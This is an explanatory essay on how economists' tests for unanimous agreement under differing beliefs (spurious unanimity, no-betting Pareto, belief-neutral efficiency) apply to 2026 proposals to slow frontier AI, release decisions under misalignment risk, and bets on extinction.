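In the summer and fall of 2026, people who had seldom agreed about AI began to call for slower development. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Some signatories wanted more than the tools (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). On September 12, the head of Anthropic proposed outside evaluators inside every frontier lab, common limits on the pace of progress in democratic countries, and talks with authoritarian governments (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the general direction (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Senator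 Bernie Sanders, a critic of the industry, was already pushing for a forced pause.

The proposed slowdown drew opposition just as quickly. President Trump called it a conspiracy that benefits China, and Chinese state media called it an American strategy of containment (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). On September 18, four paying users of AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

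| Who | Position on a slowdown | What they expect it to do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | For | Give labs time for alignment work without costing them their commercial advantage or the US its lead | Amodei |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | May be necessary | Give society time to "harden" against new AI capabilities | Axios |
| Leo Gao, OpenAI | For | Let humanity survive a runaway "intelligence explosion" | Axios |
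| David Sacks, former Trump official | Against waiting for government to impose one | Let adversaries catch up | Berkowitz |
| Donald Trump | Against | Help China | Hsiao |
| Chinese state media | Against | Hold China back | Hsiao |
| The four subscribers | Against an agreement between companies | Make paid subscriptions less valuable | Huamani |

The clearest case of Mongin's pattern is among the opponents of a slowdown. Trump opposes it because he thinks it would help China, and Chinese state media oppose it because they think it would hurt China. They disagree about both the effect on China and whether helping China is good. These are not two independent objections, because if one side is right about the effect, the other side's argument fails.

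Some of the support looks genuine by Mongin's standard. Amodei believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The two work for competitors, but they see the same danger and want to avoid it for the same reason.

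It is less clear that Amodei and Sanders agree on a policy to which Mongin's argument applies. The argument depends on people comparing the same two options, and "slowdown" can mean very different ones. Sanders wants to make the most advanced AI illegal. Amodei wrote in September that pacing does not mean halting training, and in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause infeasible and undesirable. Berkowitz doubted that even the four labs meant the same thing by "slow".

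Many critics suspect that the labs' leaders have reasons they don't state. Mongin's variant of the bridge example resembles this suspicion and involves no uncertainty. Everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the traditional way of life and make poor people more comfortable. Cynics dislike the added comfort, since better-off people may demand more say in politics, but support the bridge because they want the old ways gone. Sentimentalists support it for the comfort and accept the loss of the old ways. A rule on AI could similarly make systems safer and protect the largest companies from competition. People who want safety and people who want protection could back the same rule while agreeing completely about its effects.

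### Where the evidence on motives runs out

The public evidence cannot show how many of the leaders, if any, are cynics in this sense. Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to Anthropic's commercial interests. He argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit the company and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay its stock market listing (Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Altman did delay OpenAI's listing, saying the company had too much safety work to do. That is stronger evidence of concern than an essay because the delay might cost OpenAI money, though companies also postpone listings for ordinary financial reasons.

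Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the suspicion is plainly wrong, because AI company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies and researchers without ties to big companies are just as worried. Both points are good evidence that the leaders believe in the danger. They are weaker evidence of what the leaders expect from this particular slowdown, because someone can sincerely fear a catastrophe and also notice that a joint limit would protect their company's lead.

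Sacks proposed a test: OpenAI and Anthropic should slow down without waiting for the government, and if they did not, everyone would know that they were seeking regulation that favored them. Reason's *AI executives want international regulation. They could just slow down themselves* (2026) makes the same challenge in its headline. Slowing down alone would be strong evidence that a lab is sincere, but refusing would be much weaker evidence that it is insincere, because a sincere lab may also refuse if it thinks a more reckless competitor would take its place. The employees' statement in July mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Endorsing a joint slowdown is even weaker evidence, and barely changes the odds between the two explanations, because a frightened lab would do so and so would a leading lab that wanted to keep its rivals behind.

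The lawsuit may not settle the matter either. The plaintiffs trace the alleged coordination from the July statement to the four leaders' posts on September 12, but a court could find that the companies made an agreement without finding out why each wanted it. The plaintiffs' own reasons are also mixed. They argue that slower progress gives subscribers less for their money, while their lead attorney warned that AI "could kill us all" if companies controlled safety through private agreements.

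### Counting only agreement with shared reasons

Mongin considers a weaker version of the Pareto principle. The observer would have to respect a unanimous preference if and only if people also agreed on which events are more likely and which consequences are better. The observer could then reject the bridge and the early release, and the weaker principle avoids a known impossibility result about combining people's beliefs and values. Mongin still finds it unconvincing, because people with private evidence can agree on all of this and be wrong in a way that an observer who heard from everyone would notice.

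A more practical objection is that the repair discards too much agreement. In the release example, someone who puts misalignment at 15% and someone who puts it at 60% both want the lab to wait, and they agree on how good or bad each outcome would be. But only the second thinks the system is probably misaligned, so their probability rankings differ. Read literally, the repair would ignore their agreement, even though they have essentially the same reason for it.

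The result can also depend on how finely someone describes the danger. Suppose Carol puts the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment at 12% and from terrorists misusing the system at 1%, while Dan reverses these figures. If the two catastrophes are equally bad and cannot both happen, each sees a total risk of 13%, which is above the cutoff, and wants the lab to wait. They agree that a catastrophe is less likely than not but disagree about which one is more likely. Mongin concedes that whether unanimity counts as spurious depends on how one defines people's reasons.

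Carol and Dan's agreement still seems much sturdier than the agreement on an early release, so a rule that treats the two cases alike is too blunt. An observer who found Carol and Dan each half convincing would put each danger at 6.5%, for the same 13% total, and would want the lab to wait. An observer who averaged the views of the supporters and opponents of controls would value each set of rules at 5 and have no preference between an early and a late release.

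Political coalitions look more like Carol and Dan's agreement, with reasons that conflict as much or more. A majority for slowing AI down would probably include people who fear extinction, people who fear for their jobs, and people who consider one of these fears absurd. If agreement counted as public support only when people shared the same reasons, hardly any law would have public support.

### Votes and reasons

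Mongin avoids this conclusion by separating the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the idea that political decisions are legitimate only if they originate in the people. A vote is a decision, and people often vote for something other than what they most prefer. Everyone might vote for the same presidential candidate even though some preferred another and voted strategically. The Pareto principle would not apply to that election, because the voters' preferences were not unanimous, but the president would still be legitimate. Mongin thinks that majorities whose members have conflicting reasons are a real problem for democracy, though not serious enough to call democratic sovereignty into question.

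By this standard, a law that slowed AI development could be legitimate even if its supporters wanted it for contradictory reasons, but an agreement among four companies could not have the same authority, however good its effects. Similarly, the antitrust plaintiffs don't object if the companies ask Congress or the White House for regulation, or even for an exemption from antitrust law, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Karpf also wants government to set the rules. So does Noah (2026), who thinks in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* that Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI.

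Legitimacy does not make a law effective, and legislators still have to decide how to vote. A coalition with contradictory expectations may also be short-lived. If a law delayed new systems and the delay increased public fear, supporters who had expected it to calm the public would have reason to seek its repeal.

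## Telling a useful trade from a bet on AI risk

Carol and Dan agree that a lab should wait, and supporters and opponents of strict controls agree on an early release. Mongin's weaker Pareto principle does not distinguish these two agreements. Gilboa and colleagues distinguish them by asking whether the people who agree could have done so for the same reason. Carol and Dan could have, since Dan would still want the lab to wait if he adopted all of Carol's probabilities. This is impossible for the supporters and opponents of controls, because supporters want the early release only if it is more likely than not to bring controls, and opponents want it only if it is less likely than not to do so.

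### The two conditions

Suppose people can swap their present situation, g, for another, f. A person is *involved* in the swap if there is at least one state in which they are not indifferent between the two. Then f no-betting Pareto dominates g if it meets two conditions:

1. Every involved person prefers f to g, judging by their own probabilities.
2. Some single assignment of probabilities to the states, p₀, would make every involved person prefer f to g if they all held it.

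In symbols, the second condition requires that for every involved person i, adding up over the states s,

Σ p₀(s) × uᵢ(f(s)) > Σ p₀(s) × uᵢ(g(s))

where uᵢ is the value that person i puts on an outcome.

Whether someone is involved depends on what they value, not on what they believe. A person is involved in an AI system's release if the system would harm them were it misaligned, even if they are certain that it is aligned.

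Nobody has to hold p₀, and it can lie outside the range of beliefs people do hold. Gilboa and colleagues reason that when two people's beliefs contradict each other, at least one person is wrong, and both may be. Because p₀ doesn't depend on anyone's actual beliefs, anyone who knows what people value can check the second condition without asking what they believe, which they might misreport.

Ann and Bill's bet on the oil price meets the first condition but fails the second, because Ann gains only if the probability of expensive oil is above one half, and Bill only if it is below. Alice and Bob's exchange of fruit meets both conditions because it involves no uncertainty.

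### Funding an AI lab

People with different beliefs can still make deals that pass the test. For example, Agnes, a computer scientist, needs $1 million to start a company that will be worth $10 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. She puts the chance of success at 90% but won't risk her own money. Barry, who runs a venture capital fund, puts it at 30%. He supplies the million in return for half the profit.

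Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, work out when each of them gains. Barry makes $4.5 million if the company succeeds and loses $1 million if it fails, so with a probability of success q he comes out ahead on average when

4.5q − (1 − q) > 0

which means q above 1/5.5, or about 18%. Agnes puts in no money and gains at any q above zero. Every probability over 18% therefore makes the deal attractive to both, including Agnes's own 90%. They disagree widely, but the deal does not depend on it, and Barry would only be keener if he came to share her optimism.

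The same analysis applies if Agnes is founding an AI lab, as long as the only uncertainty is commercial. But there may also be a state in which the lab's system is misaligned and harms people who never dealt with Agnes or Barry. Gilboa and colleagues define an outcome to include everything that matters to anyone, so these people are involved even though the deal doesn't require their consent. If they expect to lose from the deal, it fails the first condition. Whether a funding round passes can therefore depend on whether the analyst includes the catastrophe among the states.

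In the release example, releasing the system and holding it back both fail the first condition, because the public objects to release and the lab objects to holding back. Both options meet the second condition, since the two sides would agree if they shared any belief above or below the cutoff. The test therefore cannot rank the two options. Gilboa and colleagues designed it to be cautious, so it can disqualify an ordinary Pareto improvement but never add one. It is useful only for arrangements that everyone involved already accepts.

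### A bet between the lab and the public

The lab and the public could easily find such an arrangement. Suppose a contract has the public pay the lab 1 if the system is aligned and the lab pay the public 10 if it is not. (The numbers are invented, and Gilboa and colleagues do not discuss AI.) Assume for now that neither side minds risk as such. The lab, which puts the chance of misalignment at 2%, expects to gain 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.78. The public, which puts it at 20%, expects to gain 0.20 × 10 − 0.80 × 1 = 1.2. Both would sign, so the contract meets the first condition.

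For any shared probability p of misalignment, the contract is worth

1 − 11p to the lab and 11p − 1 to the public.

The lab gains only if p is below 1/11, or about 9.1%, and the public gains only if p is above 1/11. No shared belief makes both gain, so the contract fails the test. This threshold equals the cutoff for release because the payments have the same 1-to-10 ratio as the benefit and loss from releasing the system.

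Gilboa and colleagues prove three results that explain what goes wrong. According to Theorem 1, a deal meets the second condition if and only if every weighted mix of the people involved is better off in at least one state. An equal mix of the lab and the public is never better off, because the gains and losses cancel: 1 against 1 if the system is aligned, and 10 against 10 if it is not. In the start-up deal, Agnes and Barry both gain if the company succeeds, so any mix of the two gains as well. The mix can be read as a measure of total welfare, or as a person who does not yet know whether they will be the lab or the public. The proof uses a game in which one player picks a state to make the deal look good and an opponent picks a person to make it look bad. By a standard theorem, who commits first makes no difference when both may randomize.

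A pure bet never passes (Proposition 2). Nobody involved in a pure bet faces any risk beforehand, and the bet only moves existing money between them. As with Ann and Bill, the bet creates no money, so under a shared belief nobody can expect to gain unless someone else expects to lose. Risk-averse people have even less reason to accept.

By Theorem 2, a bookie who sees traders accept a deal that fails the second condition learns enough to design a new bet that would tempt at least some of them from any riskless starting point. The bookie needs to know what the traders value, but not their probabilities. For example, after seeing the lab and the public sign their contract, a bookie could offer a bet in which the public pays 1 if the system is aligned and the lab pays 10 if it is misaligned. The bookie would keep a tenth of either payment and pass the rest to the other side. If the lab puts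 the chance of misalignment at 2% and the public puts it at 20%, both would still accept, and the bookie would profit whatever happened. A bookie can't learn enough to do this from a deal that meets the condition, because people with identical beliefs might also have made it.

Gilboa and colleagues suggest that financial regulators might ask the parties to a large deal to name one belief under which none of them would expect to lose. They think the case for this requirement is strongest for institutions that manage other people's money. By that standard, two pension funds should not trade contracts on AI catastrophe merely because their managers disagree about how likely it is.

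### The same payment as insurance

The proposition on pure bets covers only people who start without risk. Suppose instead that the system is already in use and would cost the public 100 if it proved misaligned, and that the public is averse to risk, with each doubling of its wealth adding the same amount to its well-being. The contract is unchanged, and the lab still does not mind risk and can be relied on to pay.

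| | Public's wealth without the contract | With the contract | Change in well-being, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| System aligned | 110 | 109 | −0.013 |
| System misaligned | 10 | 20 | +1 |

The payments are the same as in the bet, but they now reach the public when it is poor. The public therefore gains whenever p × 1 is greater than (1 − p) × 0.013, which is true for any p above about 1.3%. The lab still gains when p is below 9.1%. Both would sign if they shared a belief of 5%, so the contract passes.

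The trade must offset a risk that the trader already faces, not just some unrelated risk. Gilboa and colleagues give the example of two people who bet on a soccer match. Their health and savings are uncertain, but neither depends on the match, so the bet doesn't protect them against those risks. A hedge fund that bought the lab's contract without standing to lose from misalignment would be in the same position. In the simplest case, where two equally risk-averse people divide a fixed total, a trade meets the second condition if it brings both closer to having the same wealth in every state and fails if it moves them further away.

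Insurance against an AI catastrophe would seldom be this simple, because the insurer may suffer too. A lab that would lose most of its wealth in the same event would charge far more than 1 to promise 10. The contract also only changes who bears the loss of 100, not the size of the loss.

### Paying the public to accept a release

By offering payments, the lab could even get the public to consent to a release the public would otherwise oppose. In this version of the release example, the lab receives the whole benefit of 10, the public bears the whole loss of 100, and again neither minds risk. The lab offers the public 5 if the system is aligned and 85 if it is not. The public puts the chance of misalignment at 20%, so it expects to gain 0.80 × 5 − 0.20 × 15 = 1. The lab puts it at 2%, so it expects to gain 0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 85 = 3.2. Both want the release on these terms. They would still want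 it if they shared the lab's 2%, so the release now passes the test.

This should not reassure anyone who believes the public's estimate. At 20%, the lab's expected loss from the deal is 13 (0.80 × 5 − 0.20 × 85 = −13), so the two sides together still lose 12, the same as without payments. The public agreed only because it expects the lab to bear the loss from the lab's own mistake.

Gayer and colleagues propose a stricter test that would catch this, in which everyone must also expect everyone else to gain. In their example, Ada will work 16 hours a day for three years on a company that her investor, Babbage, thinks has a 30% chance of success. Babbage is happy to fund her, but he would tell her not to do it if she were his daughter. The deal passes no-betting Pareto dominance but can fail the stricter test. The drawback of the stricter test is that an observer has to know what everyone really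 believes.

The lab also needs the promise to pay after a catastrophe to win the public's consent. Without it, the public would expect a loss even if the lab gave away its entire benefit of 10 whenever the system was aligned. With these numbers, no deal can satisfy both sides unless the lab promises at least about 65 of the 100. A bankrupt lab could not keep that promise, which is a problem for liability rules as well.

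### How easily a shared belief can be found

A test that passes a deal whenever some shared belief would make it good for everyone may be too lenient. Gilboa and colleagues discuss a case in which Abigail and Bart each have two units of income and can invest them in a joint product. Abigail gets 3 and Bart nothing in state 1, Bart gets 3 and Abigail nothing in state 2, and each gets 4 in state 3. Abigail is certain of state 1 and Bart is certain of state 2. The deal passes because both would gain if the three states were equally likely, but that gain depends on state 3, which both consider impossible.

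Gilboa and colleagues defend this result on the grounds that at least one of the two is wrong about something they were certain of, so an observer may also doubt their other beliefs. But the researchers admit that one could rescue any bet by adding a possible state of the world in which it brought everyone "eternal bliss". This weakness matters for AI because promoters of a deal can nearly always describe a future in which the technology makes everyone rich.

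*Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance* (Qu, 2017) allows a shared belief only if it keeps every probability on which the people involved already agree. The probability of State 3 would then have to stay at zero, and Abigail and Bart's deal would fail the test. This seems a sensible fix for AI contracts, although it too requires an observer to know people's beliefs.

Gayer and colleagues show that two trades can each pass the test even though their combined effect fails it. They also show that a series of passing trades cannot add up to a pure bet if each trade only redistributes existing wealth.

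The original test also assumes that people have exact probabilities, but many would rather say that the chance of misalignment is between 1% and 20%. Gilboa and Samuelson (2022), in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, therefore allow people to justify a trade by a shared range of probabilities. Each person judges each option by the probability in that range that makes it look worst.

For example, suppose a compliance firm will earn 4 if legislators pass strict AI rules and nothing otherwise, while a data center builder will earn 4 only if they don't. The two can merge and split their earnings equally, but lawyers will take half, which leaves each firm with 1 whether or not the rules pass. If both firms are risk-neutral, no single probability of strict rules makes the merger good for both, because the compliance firm gains only if that probability is below 25% and the builder gains only if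 it is above 75%. But if both take every probability from 20% to 80% seriously and judge each option by its worst case, each values its original position at 0.20 × 4 = 0.8 and prefers a certain 1, so the merger passes the amended test.

Vague beliefs do not make a pure bet acceptable, however. The proofs in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* show that the old and new tests coincide when everyone starts without risk. Vagueness may even prevent bets. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) describes earlier results showing that people who judge by the worst case and face no risk as a group cannot all gain by betting if at least one probability is plausible to all of them. If the lab took 1% to 10% seriously and the public 5% to 30%, the lab would judge the contract above at 10%, the public at 5%, and both would refuse to sign.

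### Betting on extinction

Insurance pays out when the bad outcome happens, but human extinction would leave nobody to pay or be paid. A contract that promised the public 10 units, or even 10 trillion, after extinction would therefore be worthless to it. People who want to bet on extinction have to transfer the money beforehand.

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who finds the fear of extinction by AI fanciful, made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects it to happen. Under the terms published in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan 2017), Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. Caplan also wins if a person deliberately ends the world with an AI under their control. He says he would have offered the same odds on the end of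 the world from any cause, since he could not collect if the world ended.

Whether this is a bet or a loan depends on the interest rates each man could get elsewhere. Suppose both can borrow and save at 2% a year above inflation. The $200 due in 13 years is then worth about $155 today, so Yudkowsky expects to gain only if he thinks the chance of having to repay is below 65%, which means putting the chance of extinction by 2030 above roughly 35%. Caplan expects to gain only if he puts it below that. The deal is therefore a bet, because no single estimate lets both men expect to gain. But suppose Yudkowsky would have to pay a bank 8% above inflation. The $200 is then worth only about $74 to him today, and he gains even if extinction is impossible. Both men could believe it is impossible and still sign, so the deal could be an ordinary loan. Caplan calls it mainly a bet that real interest rates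 stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 would double in 13 years.

The terms have since worsened for the pessimist. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying $250 to Greg Colbourn, who will owe him $500, again adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until the same date. Caplan would then double his money in under four years, instead of about thirteen. At a 2% interest rate, the money alone would make the bet worthwhile for Colbourn only if he put the chance of extinction by 2030 above about 46%. People may have other reasons to bet, such as publicity for their views.

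Caplan also argues that people who took their fear of AI seriously would borrow massively to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claimed to. This argument may count against someone who is nearly certain of extinction by 2030, but it is weak evidence about more moderate pessimists. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade is about 1% a year, which would justify paying only about one percentage point more interest than usual. Someone with that view would also expect to have to repay the debt, and would need to keep enough money to do so. Even a convinced pessimist may not want to spend the last years on luxuries. So we can infer little from the scarcity of such bets about how many people believe extinction is likely.

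### Why optimists may not want to prevent disasters

If people and markets would survive a disaster, those who fear it can buy insurance from those who don't, which can weaken support for preventing it. In *Preventing Controversial Catastrophes*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Baker, Hollifield and Osambela (2018) model an economy in which disasters occasionally destroy part of the capital stock. Two groups agree about how much damage a disaster does but not about how often one occurs. They trade freely in financial markets, where the optimists in effect sell insurance to the pessimists. Baker and colleagues chose the size of the disagreement to match the spread of professional forecasts of US economic growth.

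They then ask what permanent consumption tax both groups would accept to fund a policy against disasters, and compare it with the tax people would accept in a similar economy where everyone agrees.

| Policy | Acceptable tax if everyone agrees | Acceptable tax if the groups disagree | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make disasters almost harmless | 55.3% | 46.1% | About 17% |
| Eliminate disasters | 55.7% | 38.1% | About 32% |
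| Eliminate disasters, with no payments between the groups to win support | 55.7% | 33.8% | About 40% |

The first policy prevents most of the harm from misalignment but leaves people free to bet on whether misalignment will happen. Willingness to pay for it still falls by about 17%, because the pessimists already have private insurance and need the policy less. The second policy prevents misalignment altogether. It removes slightly more danger, yet the two groups would pay less for it, because it also ends a trade from which both expect to profit. The optimists would no longer collect premiums for a risk they consider small, and the pessimists would lose insurance they consider cheap.

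In another experiment, both groups initially agree that minor disasters are rare, and the government proposes a policy that will make them more frequent. The optimists expect an increase from 0.10 to 0.11 a year, and the pessimists expect an increase to 0.40. Both groups think the policy is harmful in itself, but for most divisions of wealth between them, both would give up more than 10% of consumption to have it because it gives them something to bet on. No belief between theirs could justify this for both groups at once. A belief that the policy makes disasters rarer might do so, but neither group holds it, which is a good reason to restrict the shared beliefs that the test allows.

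Baker and colleagues do not discuss AI, but their model suggests how optimists who hold AI shares might behave. If frightened investors sell AI shares cheaply, people who think the danger is small can buy them and expect high returns. A rule that clearly removed the danger would raise the price of the shares these optimists already own, but it would also end their chance to buy more at low prices. They might therefore pay more for measures that limit the damage from an AI failure than for measures that prevent one.

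The percentages should not be applied to AI, because disasters in the model strike about 0.7 times a year on average and the insurers always pay. Everyone in the model can also trade, but in reality people with no savings have no private insurance to fall back on, so disagreement among investors gives them no reason to want less prevention.

People who fear AI may also have a reason to buy AI shares. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models households that fear a sudden advance in AI will take away much of their income. In the main calculation, such an advance raises total consumption by half but cuts the typical household's by a quarter. AI shares would rise in value just when these households needed money, so buying them is partial insurance rather than a bet. The insurance is incomplete because founders and early investors hold much of the most valuable equity privately. It is also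 worth less the more likely the advance is to cause extinction, since the shares would pay nothing in that case.

Households that cannot insure themselves might reasonably try to block AI development even if its benefits were likely to exceed its costs. AI agents wrote most of Chen's paper, including this result, and Chen notes in the preface that the result holds only if the model leaves out extinction.

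## Judging a deployment under every reasonable belief at once

The no-betting test covers only changes that everyone involved already wants, so it cannot settle a dispute over a release that the public opposes. Brunnermeier and colleagues propose a test that does not require consent. A planner, such as a regulator, is sure that some people's beliefs are distorted but cannot tell whose. The planner compares two options by total well-being and ranks one above the other only if that ranking holds under every reasonable belief. They developed the test in response to the 2008 financial crisis, which they attribute partly to distorted beliefs. Economists could already explain why bad incentives justify regulation, but they had no comparable way to judge the harm from bad beliefs.

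### The pillow bet

The economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson once argued about a pillow. Joe was 90% sure that it contained natural down, and Bob was 90% sure that it didn't. They agreed that the loser would pay the winner $100. To find out who was right they had to cut the pillow open, and the winner would then replace it for $50. Each man expected to gain

0.9 × ($100 − $50) − 0.1 × $100 = $35

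so by the usual definition the bet was a Pareto improvement. But the $100 only moves from one man to the other, and the pillow is ruined either way. Together they end up $50 poorer whoever is right. The bet might still be worthwhile if they enjoyed betting for its own sake, which a planner could find out by asking them.

The expected loss need not be the same under every belief. Suppose that a new pillow costs $50 if the old one was natural and $20 if it was artificial. The expected loss is then $47 by Joe's probabilities and $23 by Bob's. A planner who cannot choose between their beliefs still knows that the bet wastes money.

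### Two versions of the criterion

The reasonable set contains every weighted average of the beliefs that people actually hold. If Πᵢ is person i's belief, each member of the set has the form

Πʰ = Σ hᵢ × Πᵢ, where no weight hᵢ is negative and the weights add up to 1.

For Joe and Bob, the set of reasonable beliefs contains every probability of natural down from 10% to 90%. If everyone accepts some overall statistic, every belief in the set must agree with it too. Brunnermeier and colleagues let a planner widen or narrow the set for good reason, but deciding whose beliefs belong in it is hard.

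In the first version of the criterion (Definition 1), option x is belief-neutral superior to option y if, for every Πʰ in the set,

Σ λᵢ × Eʰ[uᵢ(x)] ≥ Σ λᵢ × Eʰ[uᵢ(y)]

and the inequality is strict for at least one Πʰ. Here uᵢ is person i's well-being, λᵢ is the weight the planner gives it, and Eʰ is the expected value according to Πʰ. The planner applies one belief to everybody at a time. Ordinary Pareto reasoning applies Joe's belief to Joe and Bob's to Bob, which is how both men can expect to win.

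If the planner weights Joe and Bob equally, leaving the pillow alone is superior to the bet. If the weights are very unequal, the planner may have no verdict. Under Joe's belief, Joe gains $35 from the bet and Bob loses $85, so a planner who cared about Joe more than 2.4 times as much as about Bob would approve of the bet under Joe's belief and disapprove of it under Bob's.

The second version (Definition 2) avoids having to choose weights. An outcome y is belief-neutral Pareto inefficient if, for every Πʰ in the set, there is a feasible alternative yʰ such that

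Eʰ[uᵢ(yʰ)] ≥ Eʰ[uᵢ(y)] for every person i

with a strict gain for somebody. The alternative can differ from one belief to the next. By Joe's belief, the bet amounts to an expected payment of $80 from Bob to Joe plus a ruined pillow. If Bob simply handed over $80, Joe would be $45 better off than with the bet and Bob $5 better off. By Bob's belief, the same holds with the names reversed. Nobody has to make these payments, which serve only to show the waste. An outcome is belief-neutral efficient if no such alternative exists under any belief in the set. Many outcomes are neither efficient nor inefficient in this sense.

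A different pillow shows how easily a verdict can disappear. Suppose Bob is 90% sure that the filling is poisonous. If he is right, taking the pillow away from the public brings a benefit of $100, and nobody has to pay for a new one. For a probability q of poison, the bet changes total wealth by

100q − 50(1 − q) = 150q − 50

which is negative if q is below one third and positive if it is above. The total is −$35 by Joe's 10% and +$85 by Bob's 90%. The planner cannot rank the bet against leaving the pillow alone, and Brunnermeier and colleagues advise planners not to intervene in such cases.

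### Applying the criterion to a release

The release example works like the poisonous pillow, though Brunnermeier and colleagues do not discuss AI. A planner who gives the public's belief a weight of h and the lab's a weight of 1 − h puts the probability of misalignment at 2% + 18% × h. Release is then worth 7.8 − 19.8h, which is positive if h is below about 0.39 and negative if h is above it. The criterion requires a verdict that holds for every h, so the planner cannot rank release against holding back.

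The result changes if the two estimates fall on the same side of the 9.1% cutoff:

| Lab's estimate | Public's estimate | Value of release across the set | Belief-neutral superior option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | +7.8 to −12 | Neither |
| 10% | 20% | −1 to −12 | Holding back |
| 2% | 6% | +7.8 to +3.4 | Release |

The value of release falls in a straight line as the probability of misalignment rises, so the planner only has to check the lowest and highest estimates. One confident optimist can therefore prevent a verdict against release, just as one firm pessimist can prevent a verdict in favor.

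A lab that put the chance of misalignment at 10% and cared about everyone equally would hold back on its own. The verdict in the second row matters when the lab has other reasons to release. For example, if it counted the whole benefit but only a tenth of the loss, it would expect to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. The planner could then object using the lab's own estimate of the risk, without siding with the public. The criterion therefore works well against conflicts of interest, but it cannot stop a lab that sincerely believes misalignment is very unlikely.

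The third row shows a different weakness. Everyone approved of release, but it would be worth −6.5 if the true probability were 15%. Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that their criterion can miss mistakes everyone shares, because they designed it to find harm caused by disagreement.

The Pareto version does not resolve the dispute either. Suppose the lab receives the whole benefit and the public bears the whole loss. At a 20% chance of misalignment, the lab expects to gain 8 from a release and the public expects to lose 20, so both would be better off if the public paid the lab 10 not to release. At 2%, the lab expects to gain 9.8 and the public expects to lose 2, so both would be better off if the lab paid the public 5 and went ahead. Each option is therefore wasteful under some beliefs in the set and not under others. Efficiency in this sense also does not depend on who ought to pay,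 though many people would see the first payment as extortion, since the public would be paying not to be put in danger.

### Five labs that each trust themselves

The planner can reach a verdict on the pillow because one loss is certain. In another model, about seat belts, the planner can reach a verdict because people agree on the average risk, even though they disagree about each person's risk.

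Each of N motorists decides whether to wear a belt. Wearing one costs c in inconvenience and prevents an injury that would cost d. Everyone knows that a fraction µ of motorists will crash, but each is certain that it will happen to somebody else, so nobody wears a belt. The total loss is µNd without belts and Nc if the law requires them. A seat-belt law is therefore belief-neutral superior whenever

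c < µd

that is, whenever a belt costs less than the injury it prevents on average. Brunnermeier and colleagues cite survey evidence from the 1980s that fewer than 15% of American motorists would wear belts voluntarily. They suggest that rules requiring banks to hold capital against losses might have a similar justification, if each bank expects the losses to fall on other banks.

The model carries over to AI labs, with invented numbers. Five labs are about to deploy new systems. Each is sure that its own system is safe, but all agree that one of the five will fail, at a cost of 100. A precaution that reliably prevents failure, perhaps a longer period of testing, costs each lab 5. The probabilities of failure might look like this:

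| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Lab D | Lab E | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A's belief | 0% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| Lab B's belief | 25% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| Equal average of all five beliefs | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1 |

Each row adds up to one expected failure, and so does any weighted average of the five beliefs. Without a rule, no lab takes the precaution and the expected loss is 100. A rule that binds all five labs costs 25, so it saves 75 under every belief in the set, and the planner does not need to know which lab is wrong about itself.

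Every lab would still consider its own precaution a waste of 5. It would prefer a rule that binds only the other four, because it believes that rule would prevent the failure for 20. The labs would therefore ask for five different exemptions. Brunnermeier and colleagues find the same problem among motorists, where no arrangement is belief-neutral efficient because the people who could safely go without a seat belt differ from one belief to the next.

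In the seat-belt model, a crash hurts only the motorist who has it. A misaligned system would mostly hurt people outside the lab, which leaves the total unchanged but gives the lab even less reason for caution. The model adds another reason for a rule, and this reason would hold even if labs had to pay for all the damage they caused, because a lab that is sure of its own system does not expect to cause any.

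The assumption that each lab trusts itself most is untested, but it is plausible because people often overrate themselves. Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, mentions a finding that 94% of university professors think they are better at their jobs than their average colleague.

It is harder to agree on the average failure rate. Motorists can look up how many people crashed last year, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Guerreiro and colleagues contrast Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI, with Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, who consider such fears overblown. All three have won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science. Guerreiro and colleagues also quote Sam Altman of OpenAI, who expects long-term risks that are "probably hard to precisely imagine and model".

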